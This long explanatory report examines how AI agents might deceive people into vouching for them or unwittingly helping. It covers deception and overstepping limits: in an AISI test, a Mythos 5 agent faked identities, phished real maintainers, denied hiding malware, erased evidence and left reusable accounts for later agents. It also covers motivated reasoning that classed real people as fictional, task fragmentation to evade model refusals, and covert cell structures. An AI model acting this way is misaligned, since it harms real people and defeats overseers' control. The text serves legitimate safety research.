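An agent can also use a real person's name without asking. Cass signed the name of its own user, Hannah Fry, on a letter to her member of Parliament. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes agents using a stranger's name. OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and on 26 May they began making some of their edits under the name of one of the site's administrators. Nobody knows why. Using a real person's name gives an agent the benefit of that person's track record, but the person can disown whatever the agent did.

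### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case of an AI agent inventing people to win someone's trust comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 test runs of seven models. Each run gave an agent a hacking challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

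That agent searched GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, for words related to its challenge. It found an open-source project that had nothing to do with the test and proposed a change with malicious code hidden in it. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but the agent needed approval from a maintainer, one of the strangers who looked after the project.

According to extracts from AISI's technical report quoted by Willison (2026), the agent created a second GitHub account that posed as another person and endorsed the change. It emailed both project maintainers under invented names. It also posted a fake message from an automated reviewer to convince the next AI agent looking at the project that the change had already passed.

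A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. When a GitHub user warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. The second account then said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked it for the "independent verification". A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it had timed the two comments to look unconnected. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent also rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence.

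None of this worked. The maintainer refused to approve the change, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. But AISI judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, that avoiding it depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

AISI was running agents in separate sessions when one of them left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found these and used them. The Record reports that the agents shared login details and that one wrote rules of engagement for the rest.

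These notes matter because reputations attach to accounts. An agent that runs for two days can't build a two-year record, but a series of agents that pass on the same account might. In July the accounts were only days old, so there was hardly any reputation to inherit.

### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended limits to solve the challenge.

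Willison was not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." This explains well why the agents attacked something, but less well why one of them invented colleagues to wear down a stranger, especially since AISI saw unsanctioned behaviour even in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

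It is also unclear whether the agent thought its targets were real people. Its reasoning called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. At one point, a smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning refused to continue and wrote that it would not assist with social engineering. AISI thought this refusal supported the view that the reasoning was deceptive. But the smaller model might also have refused to summarise a plan to deceive fictional people.

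Better evidence came in November. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change, this time with a simulated internet. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it kept attacking, or at least preparing to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

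Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It usually cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have. In 12% of its answers it cited the date, 2026, as evidence, although the model itself came out in June 2026. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, though they had no access to its training details. If they are right, a rule against deceiving people may offer little protection, because an agent can follow the rule and still deceive real people it has classified as fictional.

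To measure how common this behaviour is, the same researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the others exceeded 8%, and two never did it. Mythos 5.1, the next version, did it in 0.3% of runs. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

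When Mythos 5 gave up on an attack, it did so mainly because of practical obstacles. In one case, it couldn't get an email address or open a GitHub account. So even simple checks on new accounts stop AI agents from creating some fake identities.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

A human operation had already used some of the same methods, far more patiently. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it unpaid in his spare time. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements.

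In 2022 several people with no known history in the project complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow, and urged him to hand over some of the work. Collin replied that he had been having long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By early 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions of the program. In February 2024, a little over two years after their first contribution, Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many of the computers that installed it.

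Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a group. Many people suspect that the complaints came from the same operation, because the accounts that posted them did almost nothing else, but this is also unproven.

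Both Jia Tan and the Mythos 5 agent seem to have relied on invented supporters. The main difference is that Jia Tan had done two years of real work by the time trust was needed. That work earned Collin's trust, and his decision to share control of the project then served as a recommendation to everyone else. Companies and volunteers who put together Linux systems accepted Jia Tan's versions because they trusted the project. Collin was an unwitting intermediary, because he helped an invented person gain a real person's standing without knowing what he was vouching for.

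Jia Tan mostly wrote code and sent messages, which an AI agent could now do. A group of agents could run hundreds of such identities at once, each making helpful contributions to a different project. But they couldn't build a two-year history in less than two years, and maintainers probably care about how long someone has been around as well as how much they have done. Maintainers may also rely less on helpful contributions as a sign of good faith once anyone can produce them easily.

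### How persuasive AI models are

An agent with less time might try to persuade a real person to vouch for it right away. AI models can be persuasive. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again.

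The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. Professional canvassers managed 6.9. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

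The models' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

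The fourth experiment measured actions. Each participant talked to either an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The model increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The threefold ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 12 pence, but the model clearly raised more.

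In September the researchers contacted participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants from the charity experiment received another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time.

Covert persuasion has been much less effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage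 point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21.

Velez and colleagues find this reassuring for democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an open attempt at persuasion. It is less reassuring about vouching. An agent seeking a reference would ask for one openly and conceal only what the reference was for, so its request is closer to the study's open conversation than to the covert one, in which the chatbot hid that it was trying to persuade. Some of the people most worth asking, such as maintainers and landlords, also have to read messages from strangers for their work.

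### From changing minds to vouching

No one in these experiments was asked to vouch for a stranger, and there are several reasons to think people would be harder to persuade to do that.

An AI model that changes people's opinions may not change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' effects on the two could be unrelated, and in which information-dense conversations, the most effective kind for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

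The donations are closer to what an agent would need, but the threefold figure is misleading here. Donations vary in size, while vouching is mostly a yes-or-no decision, so the share of participants who gave anything is a better comparison. That share was only 6 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers. Participants were also giving from a £1 bonus to a charity they could recognise. Someone who vouches for a stranger risks their own reputation and has much less information to judge by.

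Vouching is also public, and people may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models discussed conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that argued for a theory substantially increased belief in it but had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants then wrote. Models that argued against a theory changed both participants' beliefs and their posts. This is modest evidence because the posts were only an exercise, but it suggests that someone can partly believe a false story without being ready to repeat it.

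*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An agent that needs someone to vouch for it unwittingly has to manipulate them, because people would usually refuse if they knew the true reason for the request. The charity experiment tested how well a model can argue for a real cause, but not whether it can keep up a false story while somebody checks it, which the Mythos 5 agent failed to do.

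Relationships may matter more than any of this. Everyone in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was talking to a stranger, and they warn that the AI models' advantage may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. Money mules also tend to be asked by people they know. An agent could try to become a friend, but that would mean building a relationship over months, which is closer to what Jia Tan did than to canvassing.

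Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power seen in experiments has not shown up in the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency could use it. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions some attempts, by extremist groups that use AI to expand their recruitment and by state-linked groups that use it to build false identities for job applications. But as AISI points out, such examples don't show how well the influence works.

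The lack of visible effects on elections is only weak evidence about whether agents can get people to vouch for them, because a campaign has to persuade thousands of people and an agent collective may need just one. If one maintainer in a hundred would approve a bad change, a collective could write to a hundred. But the other 99 would also have received an odd request, and any of them might mention it to somebody. In July, a public warning from one GitHub user was enough to expose the agent's change as malware.

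## Splitting a project so that no worker sees the whole

Task fragmentation means dividing a project into pieces so that nobody can tell the project's purpose from any single piece. Someone who has only a small, ordinary-looking piece has much less to be suspicious about than the GitHub user who raised the alarm in July, who could read the whole malicious change.

Ordinary division of labour also gives each worker a small piece of the job. A worker in a pin factory may only sharpen points, but they know that the factory makes pins and can go and look at one. Fragmentation hides the product from the worker. A client may do this on purpose or may not bother to explain what the work is for, and the worker usually can't tell which.

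### From a thought experiment to real cases

The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain described an early version of the problem in *Work the new digital sweatshops* (2009). He imagined Iran's leaders identifying protesters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Workers would compare photographs of a demonstrator with the faces of the country's 72 million citizens, without knowing who wanted the matches or why. Zittrain put the cost at $17,000 per protester. The cheapest tasks on the site paid a cent, so this would buy about 1.7 million tasks of roughly 42 faces each.

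Software can now do the matching, so a regime would no longer need the workers, but the example still shows why information is easy to split up. Each worker answers yes or no, and a computer in another country can add up millions of those answers.

In 2017, Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, whose online workers labelled the objects in them. The labels helped train software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. A Figure Eight executive told The Intercept (2019) that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military, and that most of Figure Eight's customers stayed anonymous. The company's workers also labelled images for driverless cars, so they could infer little about the customer from the task itself.

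When Google's employees learned about the project, several resigned, many others protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The Figure Eight executive, by contrast, knew of no discontent among the online workers. This fits the idea that people object more when they can see the whole project, though Google's engineers could also better afford to quit, and unhappy gig workers might not have told an executive.

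Some workers have tried to find out the purpose of their work and failed. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), a report by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, says that Appen, an Australian company that collects language data, held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. "Ismail" transcribed Somali recordings for Appen from a refugee camp in Kenya. He and his friends couldn't work out what the recordings were for. One two-minute clip might feature someone in a market, and the next might be about security in a city. "Will", who managed teams of Somali workers, didn't always know either. One project made him feel part of a war somewhere, but he couldn't get answers about it. The reporters could not connect Ismail's recordings to any military contract, so his account is better evidence of how little workers could learn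 than of whom they were working for.

### The dispute over "unwitting"

In June 2021, Byron Tau of the Wall Street Journal reported on Premise Data, a San Francisco company whose app pays people to take photographs, answer surveys and record prices. According to the excerpt in Law in Action's *How to Spy on Your Own Country for $1.25 per day*, Premise said in 2019 that it had 600,000 contributors in 43 countries. About half of its clients were private businesses, but it had received at least $5 million for US military projects since 2017. The app didn't tell contributors which client wanted their observations.

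In a 2019 pitch to a US special operations task force in Afghanistan, Premise wrote that tasks should "safeguard true intent". Gizmodo reports that the company told the Wall Street Journal such operations were only hypothetical. Another Premise document described "proxy activities", such as counting bus stops, which would get contributors to move around while their phones collected data in the background. If a client ordered this, the number of bus stops might not matter, and a contributor who tried to work out who needed it would not discover the task's real purpose.

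Premise (2021) objected to the word "unwitting". The company said it tells contributors from the start that it will pay for their data and sell it, and that market researchers rarely name the client because doing so could bias the results. Both sides have a point, since contributors knew that somebody would buy the data but not who or why. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the contributors broke the law, so they were unwitting in a weaker sense than a deceived money mule.

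Not knowing the client can still put workers in danger, because they will have trouble proving that the client isn't an enemy. IAPP describes a later case in which Premise's contributors in Ukraine took photographs for a research project funded by the US Defense Department and faced accusations that they were Russian agents helping to target military strikes.

### Many dirty jobs need no disguise

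Splitting up a project may not be necessary for minor wrongdoing, because many people will knowingly take part. For the study *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues collected 842,199 jobs posted on the hiring site Freelancer.com since 2004. They read a random sample of 2,000 and judged 65.4% to be legitimate and 29.2% to be "dirty". They couldn't tell what the other 5.4% were for. "Dirty" is a broad label, and a third of the dirty jobs involved writing articles to push websites up the search results. Others involved solving CAPTCHAs, opening email accounts in bulk or collecting Facebook friends.

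Many of these jobs fit together. Some people solved CAPTCHAs, which helped others to open email accounts. Still others used those email accounts to open accounts on Facebook or the classified advertising site Craigslist, where spammers could advertise. But this looks more like ordinary division of labour than fragmentation, because clients described the jobs so openly that Motoyama and colleagues could train software to find them by their wording.

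That method would miss jobs whose descriptions hid their purpose, so the study can't show how common such jobs were. The researchers suspected that jobs without the usual keywords would also be harder to market to workers. Workers who bid on at least one dirty job were mostly not specialists in that work, and 70% to 80% of their other bids were for jobs outside the abusive categories.

*Serf and Turf* (Wang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied campaigns that pay crowds of people to break websites' rules, for example by posting fake reviews. The two largest Chinese sites for this work had hosted about 79,000 campaigns. The paper puts total spending at more than $4 million, but its figures for the two sites add up to $3.2 million. Most workers received about 11 cents per submission, and almost 70% earned less than a dollar in total. Such campaigns made up 70% to 95% of the work on four smaller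 American sites, compared with 12% on Mechanical Turk, which enforced rules against them.

A worker who agrees to write a fake review knows that it is fake. Neither study covers projects that would horrify the workers, which give an organiser much more reason to hide the purpose. The evidence in both studies is also 15 years old, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become less willing to post fake reviews for money.

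Secrecy seemed to leave organisers with fewer workers. Wang and colleagues found 14 Chinese chat groups that offered the same kind of work less publicly. The groups had about 2,000 members in total, who mostly chatted idly, while the two public websites had about 180,000 workers.

### Finding a different person for every piece

Splitting a project hides the most when each piece goes to a different person, but enough workers can be hard to find. On the two Chinese websites, a small group of regulars made about three quarters of all submissions. Wang and colleagues also hired people themselves to post harmless advertisements. Six of their nine small campaigns, for 50 or 100 posts each, filled up within hours. They then offered 300 posts, with a limit of one per worker account. After four days they had 204, and they concluded that the site had only about 200 active workers for that kind of job.

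Motoyama and colleagues hired ten people to find followers for ten web pages. The sets of followers should have had little overlap, but up to half of those supplied by one worker also appeared in another's set. Only one worker's set had no overlap with the rest. The researchers suspected that the workers were using the same pool of accounts or had passed the job on to the same subcontractors. A client who splits a project among ten strangers may therefore unknowingly give several pieces to the same person.

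An agent collective would find workers more easily today, since RentAHuman alone advertises hundreds of thousands of profiles. But the pool is much smaller if the errands have to happen in one town.

### What one errand gives away

A made-up example shows how much it matters whether someone sees one errand or several. Suppose that a million clients each hire three people to do one errand apiece, and that 1 client in 1,000 is planning something illicit. Suppose also that some odd feature, such as the client's refusal to say who will be at the address, occurs in 40% of illicit errands and 2% of innocent ones.

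| What an observer sees | Illicit clients | Innocent clients | Chance that the client is illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One errand, with the odd feature | 400 | 19,980 | 2% |
| Two errands, both with it | 160 | 400 | 29% |
| Three errands, all with it | 64 | 8 | 89% |

Working in odds gives the same result. The odds start at 1 to 999, and each sighting multiplies them by 20, so after three sightings they are 8,000 to 999, or about 8 to 1.

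A worker who notices the odd feature in a single errand should therefore become 20 times more suspicious but still think the client is probably innocent. Anyone who refused all such errands would turn away about 50 innocent clients for every illicit one, so most workers who need the money would reasonably carry on. Someone who can see all three errands, such as staff at the hiring site or a worker who was given all of them, has good reason to step in.

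The 89% figure assumes that the three sightings are independent. If innocent clients who are secretive once tend to be secretive every time, the second and third sightings are much weaker evidence. If each of those two were only twice as likely with an illicit client as with an innocent one, for example, the final chance would be about 7%. The observer also has to know that the three errands belong together. Only 64 of the 1,000 illicit clients show the odd feature every time, so an observer who waited for all three sightings would miss most of them. Splitting a project still hides it much better from the workers than from someone who can put the pieces side by side.

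Seeing several pieces of a client's work alerted Krystal Kauffman, who worked on Mechanical Turk. Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, describes tasks from a client called GeoHIVE, which first asked workers to mark cranes, whales and tortoises in aerial and satellite images. Several years later, it asked them to mark border crossings in a desert, with footpaths and tyre tracks as examples. Someone who joined that week would not have noticed the change, but Kauffman felt uneasy after completing a few tasks and stopped. Kauffman and other workers then looked into the client and found that its owner, Maxar, had contracts with the US Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Kauffman never learned what the images were for.

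A worker who knows the place can also learn a lot from one errand. A Premise contributor in Afghanistan saw tasks to photograph Shiite mosques in a part of Kabul that Islamic State had attacked several times. He thought this might be spying and didn't take them. Someone in California might have thought photographing a mosque was as ordinary as photographing a supermarket.

Both workers acted on a suspicion without confirming it, and neither refusal is known to have stopped anything. The next person to see the task could accept it. A suspicious worker can threaten the whole project only by telling someone who can look at the other pieces.

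### Agents that see only a part

An organiser can hide a project's purpose from AI agents in much the same way as from people. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model can refuse only if something in the request reveals the harm. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a person can misuse several models together even when each is safe by itself, because a model that would refuse the whole job may accept a harmless-looking part of it.

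Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem remains. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) found that harmful projects succeeded more often on average when the requests arrived in separate sessions than when one model received them all together, though this was not true of every model. The paper proposes pooling the evidence about each user across sessions, much like looking at all three errands at once.

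In both papers, somebody who knows the whole plan hides it from the models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group of agents can also overlook harm when nobody is hiding anything.

Researchers gave the same programming jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight others. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to give up some safety, some savings or both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per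 patient.

The teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second job, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on one job, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another job.

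Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to try to fix the problem when they discovered it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained the second job less well, and consistently for only one model.

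The agents could have found out more, since they shared a folder and could run the whole program, but they tended to stick to the parts they had been given. Operators often want this, because an agent that changes other agents' work uninvited can cause trouble. But an organiser may not have to hide much from agents that don't look beyond their own assignments.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Group chats and mutual reviews were much less reliable. All five models were Anthropic's, the jobs were legitimate, and none involved hiring people, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a collective that arranges errands. The remedy would make sense for an honest operator whose agents might drift into something like the pyramid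 scheme in Krook's example, but a fraudster has no reason to adopt it.

### Projects that resist splitting

Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks needing little context are easier to separate and give to people or agents the delegator trusts less. Transcribing a two-minute clip is close to ideal for this, because the worker needs only the clip and software can combine the results. An agent collective could combine them itself, so no human would see the whole project.

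If a project needs a machine assembled from parts, ten people can each collect one part, but whoever puts them together will see most of the machine. Unless a robot can do the assembly, the collective needs at least one person who knows much more than the couriers.

Projects whose pieces depend on each other are also hard to split. Two people making parts that must fit together will have questions about each other's work. An agent can relay the answers so that the two never meet, but every useful answer tells them more about the project. An electrician, for example, can't wire a workshop without knowing what machines it will run.

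A large physical project can still rely on many people who don't know its purpose. Tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, and most didn't learn that they had been helping to make an atomic bomb until the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. But they worked in a guarded town that the government had built for the project, under scientists who did know its purpose. Even there, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled, staff who hadn't been told what uranium could do were storing it in ways that risked a nuclear chain reaction, and the plant could not be made safe without telling them more.

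The last step is often the hardest to disguise. In the earlier example, three innocent people could separately supply the van, the woman's working hours and the spare key. But whoever then enters her flat and carries out her belongings will know that they aren't helping with a surprise party. To keep that person unwitting too, an organiser needs a false story that explains everything they will see, like the story about a hidden-camera show at Kuala Lumpur's airport.

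## Cell-structured organisations and the cost of secrecy

People working on a project that has been split into pieces to hide its purpose can still know each other. If ten couriers all know one another and the police catch one, that courier can name the other nine. Resistance movements, spy rings and terrorist groups have tried to prevent this with a cell structure, in which each member knows only a few others and only their own part of the work. *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off* (Crossley, Edwards and colleagues, 2012) mentions a version in which the cells are "pawns" that take orders from outside and know little about the wider network. People whom an AI agent hired one at a time would be in much the same position, and each would be the only member of their cell.

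Secrecy makes it harder for people to work together because they rarely talk. News of a change of plan has to pass through several people, and nobody can stand in for a colleague they have never heard of. Secrecy can also weaken trust. *How to organize crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) presents a mathematical model of criminal organisations, which assumes that sharing information can make members trust each other more but leaves the organisation more exposed to the police. Both hierarchies and separate cells can be sensible responses to that trade-off.

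Researchers disagree about how secrecy affects a group's structure. As Everton and Cunningham explain in *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment*, some expect covert groups to have few links and no centre. Others expect a strong centre, because messages that pass through many hands are more likely to go astray, and close ties, because these build solidarity. Crossley and colleagues think the first camp is asking how to limit the damage once somebody is caught, and the second how to avoid getting caught.

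### Ten people in three arrangements

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, put numbers on the dilemma. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out their two measures. For a group of n members with m links between them, the simplest version is:

secrecy = (n² − n − 2m) ÷ n²

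information = n(n − 1) ÷ the sum of the distances between all ordered pairs of members

Secrecy is the average share of the group that stays unknown after investigators identify one member at random and trace everyone that member deals with. Information is 1 divided by the average number of steps a message takes to get from one member to another. The table compares a star (one person in the middle who deals with everyone else), a line and a group in which everyone knows everyone. The model ranks arrangements by the product of the two scores, shown in the last column.

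| Ten members | Links | Secrecy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Line | 9 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Fully linked | 45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the fully linked group, messages travel in one step, but any arrest exposes everybody. The line is slow because a message from one end to the other takes nine steps. The star has the same secrecy score as the line but is much faster, since no two people are more than two steps apart.

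The line and the star have equal scores, but their risks are importantly different. An arrest in the line always exposes two or three people. In the star, it exposes two people nine times out of ten, but all ten if the police arrest the person in the middle. The scores also apply only if investigators stop after one step. If they trace the contacts of the contacts, the line's secrecy falls to 0.56, while the star's falls to zero because everyone in it is within two steps of everyone else.

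The best arrangement also depends on how likely investigators are to notice each link. If they are unlikely to, the fully linked group does best because its members can communicate with little risk. By the formulas above, it does better than the star once the chance of exposing each link drops below one half, whatever the size of the group. This result is less safe to apply to large groups, though, because 50 people who all know each other have 1,225 links that investigators could notice. The 2019 review cites an estimate that investigators will probably detect such a group once it has more than about 1/(2p²) members, where p is the chance of detecting any one link. That is 50 members if p is 10%, but only about 12 if p is 20%.

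Lindelauf and colleagues also consider the case where well-connected members are easier to find, as they usually would be. The star's secrecy then drops from 0.72 to 0.51. A ring of ten people in which each also knows the person opposite does better overall, with a product of 0.32 against the star's 0.29. In the model, arrangements that spread the links around like this do best when being at the centre is dangerous.

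Real groups fit the theory only partly. *On heterogeneous covert networks* applies it to the people behind the 2002 Bali bombing and finds that it explains most aspects of their network, and *Leaderless covert networks* finds that the bombers had no dominant leader. But the 2019 review also describes a study of the cells behind several attacks in South East Asia and Madrid, which found that the cells became more tightly linked as the attacks approached and did little to rearrange themselves for secrecy. Rearranging takes time, which people about to carry out an attack may need for more urgent tasks.

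### Price-fixers and drug traffickers

Some of the best evidence about secret organisations comes from price-fixing by American manufacturers. In the 1950s General Electric, Westinghouse and others secretly fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment. In 1993 the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner reconstructed three of these conspiracies, in switchgear, transformers and turbines.

According to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, theories of legal business predict that routine work suits a hierarchy and complicated work suits a decentralised organisation, but the conspirators did the reverse. Fixing the price of switchgear or transformers was fairly routine, yet those two conspiracies were decentralised, with a buffer between senior executives and the managers who ran the scheme. Turbine deals were more complicated and ambiguous, but the turbine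 conspiracy was the most centralised of the three. Baker and Faulkner concluded that complex decisions could be made in secret only if top executives met face to face.

Courts were more likely to convict people who had many direct contacts in a conspiracy or who took part in one of the two decentralised conspiracies. Middle managers were also at greater risk of conviction, as were top executives in the turbine conspiracy, who had no buffer. So decentralising a conspiracy protected the people at the top, but not the participants in general.

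Not every cartel fits this pattern. In *How a cartel operates*, Ponce and Roldán (2017) used European Commission data to reconstruct a later conspiracy among makers of graphite electrodes, which steelworks use in furnaces. It was decentralised, and few of the possible links between its participants existed, possibly because its designers limited communication for security. The electrical cases still suggest that the difficulty of the work matters a great deal. A project of fifty identical errands can run on fixed instructions, but fitting out a workshop takes constant decisions, and somebody has to know enough to make them.

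Morselli, Giguère and Petit (2007) compared a drug-trafficking network with Valdis Krebs's map of the people involved in the attacks of September 11, 2001. By Crossley and colleagues' account, they argue that time pressure also matters, because traffickers want their money quickly and so accept more exposure in return for efficiency, while people with a political cause can wait. Crossley and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of group differ so neatly. The Provisional IRA, for example, also made money through crime, robbing banks and smuggling goods to pay for its campaign. They add that nearly everyone who claims evidence for this trade-off in political groups relies on Krebs's map, which covers a single operation.

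An agent collective might or might not be able to tolerate long delays. Its software can wait without difficulty, but the collective would still have to pay rent on its workshop every month.

### When the suffragettes went underground

Britain's suffragettes offer a rare chance to observe a movement before and after it became secretive. For years they broke the law partly to be arrested, because trials brought publicity. In 1913 and 1914 they turned to arson and bombing and tried to avoid arrest. Crossley and colleagues studied a Home Office list of 1,992 court appearances by 1,214 people, and counted two people as linked if they had appeared in court together.

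Between the previous phase of the campaign and the secretive one, the average number of links per person fell from 40 to 9. The share of people in the largest connected group fell from 93% to 52%, and most of the rest were in small, tight clusters. There is no sign that anyone planned a cell structure.

Some of this change may come from the records. If four women burned down an empty house and the police caught one, the list shows only her. The people in court also changed from phase to phase. But 75 people appeared in court both before and during the secretive phase, and the average number of links among them also fell, from 10 to about 3.

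In a 1981 comparison of secret societies, the sociologist Bonnie Erickson argued that danger makes groups recruit people they already trust, so old friendships shape the organisation more than any design does. If she was right, the same records should show the suffragettes drawing on fewer newcomers once they went underground. But 77% of those tried in the last phase were in court for the first time, about the same share as in the two phases before. However, the records don't show who was already friends, so women in court for the first time may have known each other for years.

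The Provisional IRA's experience fits Erickson's argument better. The group adopted cells in the 1970s to improve security, but its South Armagh brigade, one of the most effective, refused to. Elsewhere, family and neighbourhood ties linked members of different cells, and membership was often an open secret. An AI agent that hired strangers in different towns would avoid that problem, but it would also lose the trust that came with those ties, and recruits with no loyalty to a group have little reason to keep quiet about it.

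### How likely is a leak?

Suppose an agent collective uses 50 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting something odd to the police, a bank or a platform. The chance that all 50 stay silent is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one report is about 64%. If each person's chance is only 0.2%, the chance of at least one report is about 10%.

Splitting the work among more people helps the organiser only if each person becomes much less likely to suspect something and report it. If five people each have a 2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 10%. With 50 people, each would have to be ten times less likely to report to keep the overall chance the same.

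The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same event can prompt many people to talk. The electrical conspiracy was exposed this way. In October 1959 a court sent four Ohio businessmen to jail in a different antitrust case. Time's *Corporations* reports that the news frightened the electrical executives under investigation, and that some agreed to testify about their colleagues in return for immunity.

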